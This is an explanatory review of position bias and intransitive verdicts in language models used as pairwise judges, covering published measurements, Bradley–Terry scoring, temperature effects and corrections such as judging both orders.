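# Position bias and intransitive verdicts in language models used as pairwise judges

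## How a language model judges two answers, and what counts as a preference

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to assess the output of another. In one common setup, the model receives a question and two answers and must pick the better one. A model in this role is called a pairwise judge, and its choice for one pair, shown in one order, is a verdict. Verdicts cost much less than human ratings, and companies and researchers use them both to rank AI models and to train them. But verdicts are sometimes inconsistent. A judge may pick a different answer when the order is swapped, or may pick A over B, B over C and then C over A. Researchers disagree about whether these inconsistencies come from how the judge is asked, from the lack of any preference between the answers, or from the preferences themselves.

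### A judging prompt

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published an early prompt for pairwise judging. One of their questions concerned business manners, and two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, had answered it. With the answers shortened and the instructions cut to a line, the judge's input looks like this:

> *Question:* What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?
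>
> *Answer 1:* Bow in greeting. Use both hands for business cards. Come a few minutes early, in a dark suit, with a small gift.
>
> *Answer 2:* Bow and shake hands firmly. Address people by their titles. Be on time, and keep your language indirect and calm.
>
> *Which answer is better? Reply "1", "2" or "tie".*

In their full instructions, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to be impartial and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The judge writes a short explanation, then ends with one of three fixed codes, which mean that the first answer is better, the second is better or the two are tied.

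Answer 1 is whichever answer comes first, while A refers to the same answer in either position. A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose the answer in a particular position, regardless of what that answer contains. If it chooses A when A comes first and B when B comes first, the pair is an order flip. The common remedy is swap-and-average, in which the judge compares each pair in both orders and the results are averaged.

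### What people do with the verdicts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses pairwise judges for part of its work. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test called GDPval-AA, in which models complete 220 professional tasks and submit files. A program then draws two submissions for the same task, labels them A and B at random, and sends them to one of three judge models from different laboratories. A win counts as one, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. Thousands of these matches produce a single rating for each model.

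Verdicts also become training data. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the practice to Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 had a language model produce preference labels from written principles instead of paying people to label the answers. In a more recent example, *FinTrace* (2026), a study of how language models use software tools on financial tasks, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare a model's attempt at each task with a reference attempt, shown in random order. They kept only the pairs in which the judge picked the reference and used them for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to be more likely to produce the chosen text and less likely to produce the rejected text.

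When the order is random, a judge's bias toward the first answer helps and hurts every model about equally over many matches, so it mostly adds noise to a ranking. But random order doesn't correct individual pairs in a training set, so a pair that was included because the reference happened to come first stays in.

### Choices, scores and ties

A judge can also score a single answer instead of choosing between two. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls this pointwise evaluation, to distinguish it from pairwise evaluation and from listwise evaluation, in which the judge ranks a whole set. Zheng and colleagues also wrote a scoring prompt, with nearly the same criteria and a scale from 1 to 10. Scores can be used for the same kind of training as choices. For the models described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored several candidate answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and the developers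 used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Scoring needs only one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model is replaced.

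Two further differences matter more for consistency. A judge that sees one answer at a time has no first or second position to favour. And once each answer has one score, the scores can only produce a ranking, possibly with ties. Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so only the pairwise method can reveal a cycle or, on a less charitable view, create one.

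Pairwise prompts differ in which replies they allow. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists a two-option mode, in which the judge must choose one answer, a three-option mode that adds a tie, and a four-option mode that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Some prompts fall in between, such as one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) that forbids ties unless the two responses are "truly indistinguishable".

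The two-option mode is a forced choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used it to study what models value rather than how well they grade. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and required it to respond with only "A" or "B". Forced choices leave no missing entries, but a model with no preference must still produce a letter, so something other than preference determines which one. A single reply doesn't show whether this has happened.

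### Preference, indifference and completeness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another, but this leaves open what a preference consists of. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to any state of mind. Under that definition, a stable pattern of verdicts would be a preference. Most economists did not follow Samuelson. The more common view is that a choice is evidence of an underlying evaluation, and that a badly designed question can make this evidence unreliable.

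A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent, ranking the two as equally good. On either view, strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that if A ≻ B, then B ≻ A is false. The two verdicts in an order flip therefore cannot both express strict preferences that hold at the same time. Either at least one verdict has some other source, or the preference depends on the order itself.

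An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preferences can be incomplete, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This person may not be indifferent. A small improvement to one option should tip someone who is indifferent, but saving one more stone of the pyramids would probably not decide this comparison. A judge's "tie" could mean either that it is indifferent or that it cannot compare the two answers.

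Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The full rule also covers indifference, where it is easier to doubt. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so each cup seems as good as the next. Yet the first and last cups taste quite different. A judge that overlooks small differences in quality could likewise call a tie between each answer and the next in a series, but still pick a clear winner between the first and the last.

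### A cycle of three answers

A cycle is a violation of transitivity in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The encyclopedia's example uses boxes of Christmas ornaments, but it also applies to answers. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and completeness, and ignores any difference too small to notice.

| Pair | The only noticeable difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is more accurate | A |
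| B and C | B is clearer | B |
| C and A | C covers more | C |

Each verdict is reasonable on its own, and a judge can give all three. For example, C may be midway between A and B in accuracy, so that the judge detects the difference between A and B but not the smaller difference between C and either of them.

No set of scores can reproduce these verdicts. Suppose the answers have scores a, b and c, and the higher score wins. The first verdict requires a > b and the second requires b > c, so a > c. But the third requires c > a, which contradicts a > c.

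Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of answers are complete and transitive, scores that represent them always exist. For example, each answer's score can be the number of answers the agent ranks below it. Such scores are called utilities, and only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 20, 1 describe the same preferences. Mazeika and colleagues call complete and transitive preferences coherent. Many philosophers and economists hold that a rational agent must have coherent preferences, partly because of the money-pump argument, in which a trader uses a series of swaps to drain money from an agent with cyclic preferences.

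### From scores to probabilities

Real judges, human or not, do not always repeat themselves, so a record of many verdicts contains rates and not just winners. The usual tool for such records is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each item one score and derives from the difference between two scores the chance that one item beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

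If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the difference is 1 and A wins about 73% of the time. If their scores are equal, each wins half the time. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

Most people use the model in reverse, starting from the verdicts and finding the scores that make them most probable. If A has won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is close to 1. Artificial Analysis fits its ratings this way and reports them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead customarily means a win rate of about 64%. Developers use the same formula to train a reward model, a network that scores answers to guide the training of another model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the network learns to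 score chosen answers above rejected ones, with a penalty that grows as the gap shrinks or reverses.

The fit always returns scores, even when the verdicts are cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the judge could not tell the answers apart.

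The Bradley–Terry model is one of the random utility models, in which choices come from one fixed set of scores plus random noise. Because of the noise, the lower-scored answer sometimes wins even though the underlying order hasn't changed. Mazeika and colleagues use a version that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which each option's utility varies around its average in a bell curve. Each option has its own average and spread, so the model can represent an option that the judge rates erratically.

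Noise can also produce cycles. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the Bradley–Terry model, and the judge gives one independent verdict on each pair, A has a 73% chance of beating B, B has a 73% chance of beating C, and C has a 12% chance of beating A. The chance of all three verdicts is about 6%, and the opposite cycle is equally likely, so about one such trio in eight shows a cycle even though the verdicts follow from scores. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in one trio in four. A cycle among majority verdicts is much stronger evidence of intransitive preferences. If the judge compares each pair many times and gives each of the three verdicts in the cycle well over half the time, no Bradley–Terry scores fit, because in that model the answer with the higher score always has a more than 50% chance of winning.

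### Temperature and repeated verdicts

Some of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that the experimenter controls. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and draws one at random, and temperature governs how random the draw is. If a judge gives "1" a probability of 73% and "2" a probability of 27% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 88 to 12 at temperature 0.5 and about 62 to 38 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the more likely reply. Repeated verdicts therefore agree less as the temperature rises, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes this pattern in earlier research. If the judge writes an explanation first, randomness in the explanation can also affect the verdict. Researchers who want repeatable verdicts commonly set the temperature to 0, as *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment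 Systems* (2026) does in most of its tests.

A repeatable verdict may still be biased. A judge at temperature 0 that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict each time the prompt is repeated, but will prefer the other answer when the two are swapped. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore treats four things separately, namely random instability on identical input, systematic bias such as favouring the first answer, sensitivity to the prompt's wording, and disagreement between judge models. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also points out that a changed verdict can reflect wording, position or random variation between calls. Repeating the same prompt many times isolates the random variation. Any further change when the answers are swapped, or a cycle among three stable verdicts, needs another explanation.

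There are three competing readings of position-biased and intransitive verdicts. On the measurement-fault reading, biased verdicts are evidence about the test, not about what the model prefers. On the indifference reading, a model picks by position when it has no preference between the options. On the plural-preference reading, cycles arise because one model's choices mix several orderings, each of which is consistent.

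## Verdicts that followed the order of the answers, read as a measurement fault

Later work on position bias in pairwise judges usually starts from two experiments from 2023. In each, researchers showed a judge pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed. It changed often enough to cast doubt on any ranking based on only one order.

### Eighty questions in both orders

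In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to judge answers to the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, a test set for chatbots. Their prompt, written by the developers of the Vicuna chatbot, showed both answers and asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each, followed by an explanation. The answer with the higher score won. The prompt also told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment.

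Each judge compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, and then with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when shown first | Vicuna's win rate when shown second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

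The conflict rate is the share of questions on which the two orders gave different results. It counts a change from a win to a tie as well as a full reversal, so it is broader than the share of order flips.

When ChatGPT compared Vicuna's answers with its own, Vicuna won 2 of the 80 questions when its answer came first and 66 when it came second, so the order alone decided which chatbot came out ahead. Given the same answers and prompt, GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer. Its verdicts conflicted between the two orders on 37 questions, fewer than ChatGPT's did.

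Random answering can't explain ChatGPT's result. A judge that picked a winner at random would give conflicting verdicts on half of the questions, or on two-thirds if it could also call a tie and all three verdicts were equally likely. ChatGPT's rate was 82.5%, higher than both, so it must have been responding to position.

On the unequal pair, against Alpaca, GPT-4's conflict rate fell to 5.0%, while ChatGPT still changed its result on more than half of the questions. Wang and colleagues then sorted GPT-4's results by the gap between the scores it gave the two answers. Swapping the answers often changed the result when the scores were within one point of each other, but rarely when they were at least three points apart.

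### Two answers from one chatbot

For a harder test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, their own set of open-ended questions, twice at a temperature of 0.7. The two answers were so similar that even people sometimes can't tell them apart. Three model judges then compared each pair in both orders.

The default prompt calls the two chatbots Assistant A and Assistant B. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version with renamed assistants to find out whether the judges were responding to positions or to names.

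| Judge | Prompt | Same result in both orders | Leaned to the first answer | Leaned to the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

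Renaming the assistants more than doubled Claude-v1's consistency and shifted its remaining bias to the second answer. Zheng and colleagues concluded that Claude-v1 favoured the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position. The names had little effect on GPT-4. Some replies were in the wrong format.

Asking for two scores instead of a choice raised GPT-3.5's consistency to 55.0% but lowered GPT-4's to 51.2%. A shorter prompt, without the warning about position bias or the request for an explanation, lowered consistency by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4, 1.3 for Claude-v1 and 7.4 for GPT-3.5. So the warning can't have done much for GPT-4 or Claude-v1.

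GPT-3.5 strongly favored the first answer here, whereas in Wang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT, running on a version of GPT-3.5, strongly favored the second. The two studies used different answers and prompts, and Wang's prompt asked for scores before the explanation. Asking for scores doesn't explain the reversal by itself, because GPT-3.5 still favored the first answer under Zheng and colleagues' scoring prompt, by 33.8% to 11.2%.

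Consistency also varied with the kind of question. It was 86% on mathematics and coding, but 44% on science, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading the high figures as accuracy, because judges are more confident about mathematics and code even when they are wrong. In a further test, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from three other models. Its verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of questions against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation.

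### Separating bias from noise

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured position bias and random variation separately. Its November 2025 revision covers more than 150,000 judgments by 15 judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The judges had to pick a winner on MT-Bench questions but could also declare a tie on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Every pair on MT-Bench included Vicuna-13B's answer, and every pair on DevBench included a human's.

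Their first measure, repetition stability, is the share of a judge's verdicts that match its most common one when it sees the identical prompt three times at temperature 1, averaged over prompts. A judge choosing at random between two options would still score 0.75, because at least two of any three verdicts agree. Most judges scored above 0.85, and the best, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.95 or more.

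Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4's repetition stability there was 0.97, so random variation can explain only a small part of its changed verdicts.

The third measure, preference fairness, gives the direction of the bias. Let *f* be the number of pairs on which the judge's inconsistent verdicts favour the first position, and *s* the number on which they favour the second. Shi and colleagues compute

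s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f)

and rescale the result so that −1 means a complete bias toward the first answer and +1 a complete bias toward the second. The expression is less complicated than it looks. It equals (s² − f²)/(s + f), which is just s − f. After rescaling, preference fairness is the share of pairs that lean to the second answer minus the share that lean to the first.

On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku had a position consistency of 0.23 and a preference fairness of 0.75. It therefore gave inconsistent verdicts on 77% of pairs, and nearly all of them favoured the second answer. A judge with a fairness near zero can still be affected by position. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a fairness of −0.02 on DevBench but gave inconsistent verdicts on 24% of pairs, favouring the first answer about as often as the second.

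The direction of the bias often changed with the task. GPT-4 was close to neutral on MT-Bench (0.02) but leaned toward the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also close to neutral on MT-Bench (0.01) but leaned toward the second answer on DevBench (0.22). In a regression, the judge's model family, the chatbots being compared and the type of task all helped predict both consistency and direction, while the length of the texts added very little.

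Shi and colleagues also found that at least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons. Eight or more judges departed from the most common verdict on fewer than 2%. These hardest comparisons tended to involve answers of nearly equal quality, and most judges showed position bias on them.

### The case for a measurement fault

Developers use the judge in place of human raters to learn which answer people would prefer. The measurement-fault reading therefore treats the judge as an instrument, and any effect of the answers' order on its verdict as an error.

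Zheng and colleagues note that position bias also appears in human decision-making, and Wang and colleagues took the precaution of showing answers to their human annotators in random order. Position bias in people isn't usually taken as evidence that they value an answer for coming first, and on this reading, it shouldn't be taken that way in a language model either.

Changing the assistants' names or the prompt's wording changed the verdicts even though the answers stayed the same, which supports reading the inconsistency as a measurement fault. If Claude-v1's verdicts had reflected a settled preference between two answers, renaming the assistants should not have changed 32% of its results from inconsistent to consistent. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's conflict rate fell from 82.5% to 50.0% when the prompt asked which answer was better instead of asking for two scores.

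The effect of quality differences also supports reading the verdicts as a measurement fault. A limited measurement error would decide close comparisons but not lopsided ones, and the results for Alpaca and LLaMA fit that pattern. Shi and colleagues report a similar relationship across all their judges, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They infer the quality gap from the judges' own win rates and count each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that is inconsistent on every pair will therefore show a quality gap of zero, however much the answers differ, so part of the relationship follows from the definition. The gap between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B doesn't have this problem, because human raters also find a large difference in quality between the two.

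There is also evidence that the verdicts contain a usable signal despite the bias. Zheng and colleagues compared their judges with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They counted any verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie, then excluded all ties, whether the judge's or the person's. In the remaining cases, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. Claude-v1, by far the most order-sensitive of the three in the similar-answers test, did almost as well as GPT-4 once inconsistent verdicts were excluded. But it had fewer such cases, 1,475 against GPT-4's 1,944, and these were probably the easier ones.

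Finally, corrections brought the judges' verdicts closer to human ones. Three of the researchers on the Wang study independently marked each comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority verdict served as the standard. GPT-4 matched it on 52.7% of questions with the original prompt and on 62.5% after a set of corrections that included judging both orders. ChatGPT's agreement as a judge rose from 44.4% to 58.7%. The three annotators matched the majority on 71.7% of questions on average, even though each had a vote in it. If removing the order effect moves verdicts toward human judgment, it is natural to call the effect a fault.

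### How much of the gain came from swapping

The corrections had several parts, and most of the improvement came before anyone swapped the answers.

| Procedure | GPT-4's accuracy | ChatGPT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, average of three samples | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, average of six samples | 60.9% | 55.6% |
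| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The methods in the last two rows both use six samples. They differ only in that one takes all six in a single, randomly chosen order, while the other divides them between the two orders. Swapping added 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT. With 80 questions, that is one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT, which could easily be chance.

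Explaining first and averaging three samples also cut ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%, so weaker position bias may account for part of the rise from 52.7% to 62.5%. But explaining before scoring could also improve a judge with no position bias, and averaging several samples reduces every kind of random error. The rise is therefore good evidence that the original procedure was poor, but much weaker evidence that order was the main problem.

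Having a judge reason step by step before its verdict does not always reduce position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without such reasoning and measured how much their judgments changed when the order of the answers changed. The average squared difference was always lower without reasoning, even when the average absolute difference was higher. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, so the judges that answered directly had fewer cases of extreme position bias.

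Zheng and colleagues also found that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When they added three examples of good judgments to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. If inconsistency were simply an error that masked a correct verdict, removing a third of it should have raised that agreement. The examples also raised GPT-3.5's consistency, to 55.0%, but reversed its bias. Without them, it favored the first answer 50.0% of the time and the second 1.2%. With them, it favored the first 16.2% of the time and the second 28.7%.

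### A fault in the prompt or in the judge

The measurement-fault reading has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, the bias comes from the procedure, meaning the wording, the labels and the use of a single order. This does not easily explain why GPT-4 and ChatGPT showed opposite biases when Wang and colleagues gave them the same prompt, questions and answers. Since only the judge differed, at least part of the bias must come from the judge.

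The broad version accepts this and counts the judge as part of the faulty instrument. Two thermometers can err in opposite directions without either error being a preference. This reply seems fair, but it concedes that position bias is a disposition of a particular model, which the prompt can strengthen, weaken or reverse, and that we can learn something about the model from its biased verdicts. These experiments were not designed to settle whether those verdicts also show what the model prefers.

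Zheng and colleagues report that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical but showed strong position bias when the answers were merely similar, so the disposition isn't a simple reflex, either. The measurement-fault reading predicts that bias will concentrate in close comparisons, but so does the indifference reading, because a model is more likely to be indifferent between similar answers. We therefore can't choose between the two readings by looking at how quality gaps affect bias.

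### Position bias in newer judges

GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude-v1 are several generations old, and their conflict rates are outdated. Newer measurements vary too much for a single figure to replace the old rates.

Small models still often fail to change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three of them on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The verdict failed to reverse with the order on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

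*Reliability without Validity* tested a wider range of judges, 21 in all, including several large models from early 2026. It presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. On MT-Bench the difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Larger models were generally less biased, but bias could vary widely within a family, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.125. Noise does not explain Qwen3 8B's bias, because it was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 on repeated prompts.

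The same study reports how often verdicts changed with the order for 16 of the judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set. The 9% median is far below GPT-4's 35% rate of inconsistent results in 2023, but that earlier test used two answers from one chatbot, which makes the comparisons closer.

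A judge that looks nearly unbiased on one task can be strongly biased on another. *Reliability without Validity* reports a modest departure of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had the same model compare summaries of news articles from the SummEval dataset. By their criteria, its verdicts were biased in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these, and the first in both orders in only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 biased comparisons, with 273 for the second summary and 27 for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 for the second and 38 for the first.

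Zhang and colleagues summarise each judge's bias in a single number, β, which they estimate together with the quality of the answers. Under their model, if two answers are equally good and the judge doesn't declare a tie, the odds that it picks the first are exp(2β) to 1. Their estimates can be turned into probabilities:

| Judge | β | Chance of picking the second of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|
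| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is uncertain enough to be compatible with no bias at all. All three judges ran at temperature 0.

GPT-4o-mini's bias toward the second summary contrasts with its results in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where it chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. That study found a weaker tendency in GPT-4.1-mini, which did so on 17, and took the difference as a sign that position bias depends on the judge. A difference of four questions is too small to establish that on its own, but the larger studies support the same conclusion.

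### Whether reasoning removes the bias

The most encouraging recent result concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, put the correct option in positions A, B, C and D in turn, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. When they asked for a direct answer without giving examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3 1.7B but did not change it for GPT-5.2.

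Li and colleagues ran a second test in which one of 20 documents contained the answer to a question, and they moved that document to different positions in the prompt. In both tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were almost unaffected by position when they used their reasoning modes. Li and colleagues call reasoning models "nearly immune" to position bias, but that conclusion rests on these two models, and DeepSeek-V4 was already fairly even across positions on the multiple-choice questions when it thought step by step without the reasoning mode. The effect also varied with language for GPT-5.2, whose difference between positions without a reasoning mode was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

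It's unclear how far this carries over to pairwise judging. A model that works out the correct answer to a multiple-choice question can then look for it in any position, but two competent summaries may leave nothing comparable to work out. The little direct evidence is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had a position consistency of 0.76 on MT-Bench and 0.84 on DevBench, against 0.82 and 0.83 for GPT-4. *Reliability without Validity* provides no evidence on this question, because it tested its seven reasoning-capable models with reasoning switched off.

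### Proposed causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected two causes of position bias, the training data and the left-to-right design of language models, and left both for later work. Most language models process text in order, and each word can draw only on the words before it. A model can therefore take the first answer into account while processing the second, but not the reverse, so the two answers get unequal treatment even when they are equally good.

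This explains how an asymmetry can arise, but not which answer benefits. GPT-4 and ChatGPT share the left-to-right design but favored opposite positions. Even within one model, the pattern can depend on the task. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally highest when the correct option came first. When given 20 documents, most of the same models did best when the relevant one was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle.

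A model may have learned to favor the first answer if the better answer came first more often in its training examples. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from examples in the prompt. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to the direct-answer prompt, Qwen3 1.7B's difference between positions rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They suggest that the correct options in such examples may be unevenly spread over the letters. Similarly, three sample judgments reversed GPT-3.5's bias. If a few examples in a prompt can strengthen or reverse a position bias, it is plausible that millions of examples could do so during training.

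Testing either explanation properly would require retraining a judge on balanced data or changing how it processes the two answers. Shi and colleagues note that some proposed remedies act on a model's internals, which makes them impractical for closed models. People who use a closed model as a judge can change only what goes into the prompt, including the order of the answers.

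## What judging both orders removes and what it hides

Researchers commonly correct for position bias in four ways. They can have the judge compare each pair in both orders, then either record a tie when the verdict changes with the order or average the two results. They can also have it judge each pair once, in a random order, and rely on the bias to balance out over many pairs. Or they can estimate the size of the bias alongside the answers' scores and subtract it. These corrections can give different results for the same judge, and a simple model of position bias explains why.

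### A model with one preference and one bias

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 2 mean a chance of about 88%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another are just the difference between their scores. Position bias adds a second term. Suppose a judge faces a forced choice between answers x and y. Let d be its preference for x over y, and b its preference for whichever answer comes first:

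log-odds of choosing x when x comes first = d + b

log-odds of choosing x when x comes second = d − b

A negative b is a bias toward the second answer. If d is 0.4 and b is 2, the judge chooses x with a probability of 0.917 when x comes first and 0.168 when it comes second. Without position bias, the probability would be 0.599 in either order.

A bias of 2 is large but realistic. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 judging news summaries is about −4.7 on this scale, where b is twice their β. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of term to 15 judges of short factual answers and found values from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Their estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only +0.05, so b seems to depend on the task as well as the judge.

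A large position bias b does little harm when the judge's preferences between answers are larger. Claude Opus 4.8 had a b of +1.36 on the one set of answers it judged for Xu and colleagues, and it still identified all five of the best answers.

### Recording an order flip as a tie

Zheng and colleagues call judging both orders the conservative approach, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. It takes two calls per pair, but it works with any model because it doesn't require access to the judge's probabilities.

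At temperature 0, the judge chooses x whenever the log-odds are above zero. In the example they are 2.4 when x comes first and −1.6 when it comes second, so the verdict flips and the researcher records a tie. Every pair in which the absolute value of d is smaller than b also produces a tie. With no position bias, a judge with a d of 1.9 would have an 87% probability of choosing x, but with a b of 2 it produces the same tie as a judge with no preference. In this model, a flip shows only that the preference was weaker than the bias, though some researchers read it as a sign of indifference.

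At temperature 1 the outcome varies. If the two verdicts are independent, x wins in both orders 15% of the time and y wins in both orders 7% of the time. The other 78% are ties. What the researcher does with these ties matters:

- Counting each tie as half a win gives x an average score of 0.542, which understates the preference of 0.599.
- Discarding the ties leaves x with 69% of the remaining wins, which overstates it.

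The odds that both verdicts favor x rather than y are exp(d + b) × exp(d − b), or exp(2d). The bias b cancels, but the log-odds overstate the preference d by a factor of two. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the consistent pairs alone would therefore give the right ranking but double every gap, provided that b is the same for every pair and enough pairs remain.

Half-wins also make it hard to compare judges. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare answers from 66 trained models with reference answers in both orders, and scored every comparison without a consistent winner as 0.5. A judge with fewer consistent verdicts pulls every win rate toward one half. The researchers therefore compared only win rates from the same judge, since a 55% win rate from one judge may reflect a stronger preference than 60% from another.

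### Averaging the two results

If the judge returns only a letter, averaging its verdicts from the two orders gives 1, ½ or 0, which is the same as recording a flip as a tie and counting the tie as half a win. The two methods differ when the judge returns something more fine-grained, such as a score or a probability.

Wang and colleagues averaged each answer's scores across both orders. If coming first adds a fixed number of points to an answer's score, this average removes the bias exactly, because both answers get the bonus equally often. They paid $6.38 to have GPT-4 judge 80 pairs three times in each order, compared with $3.19 for three times in one order.

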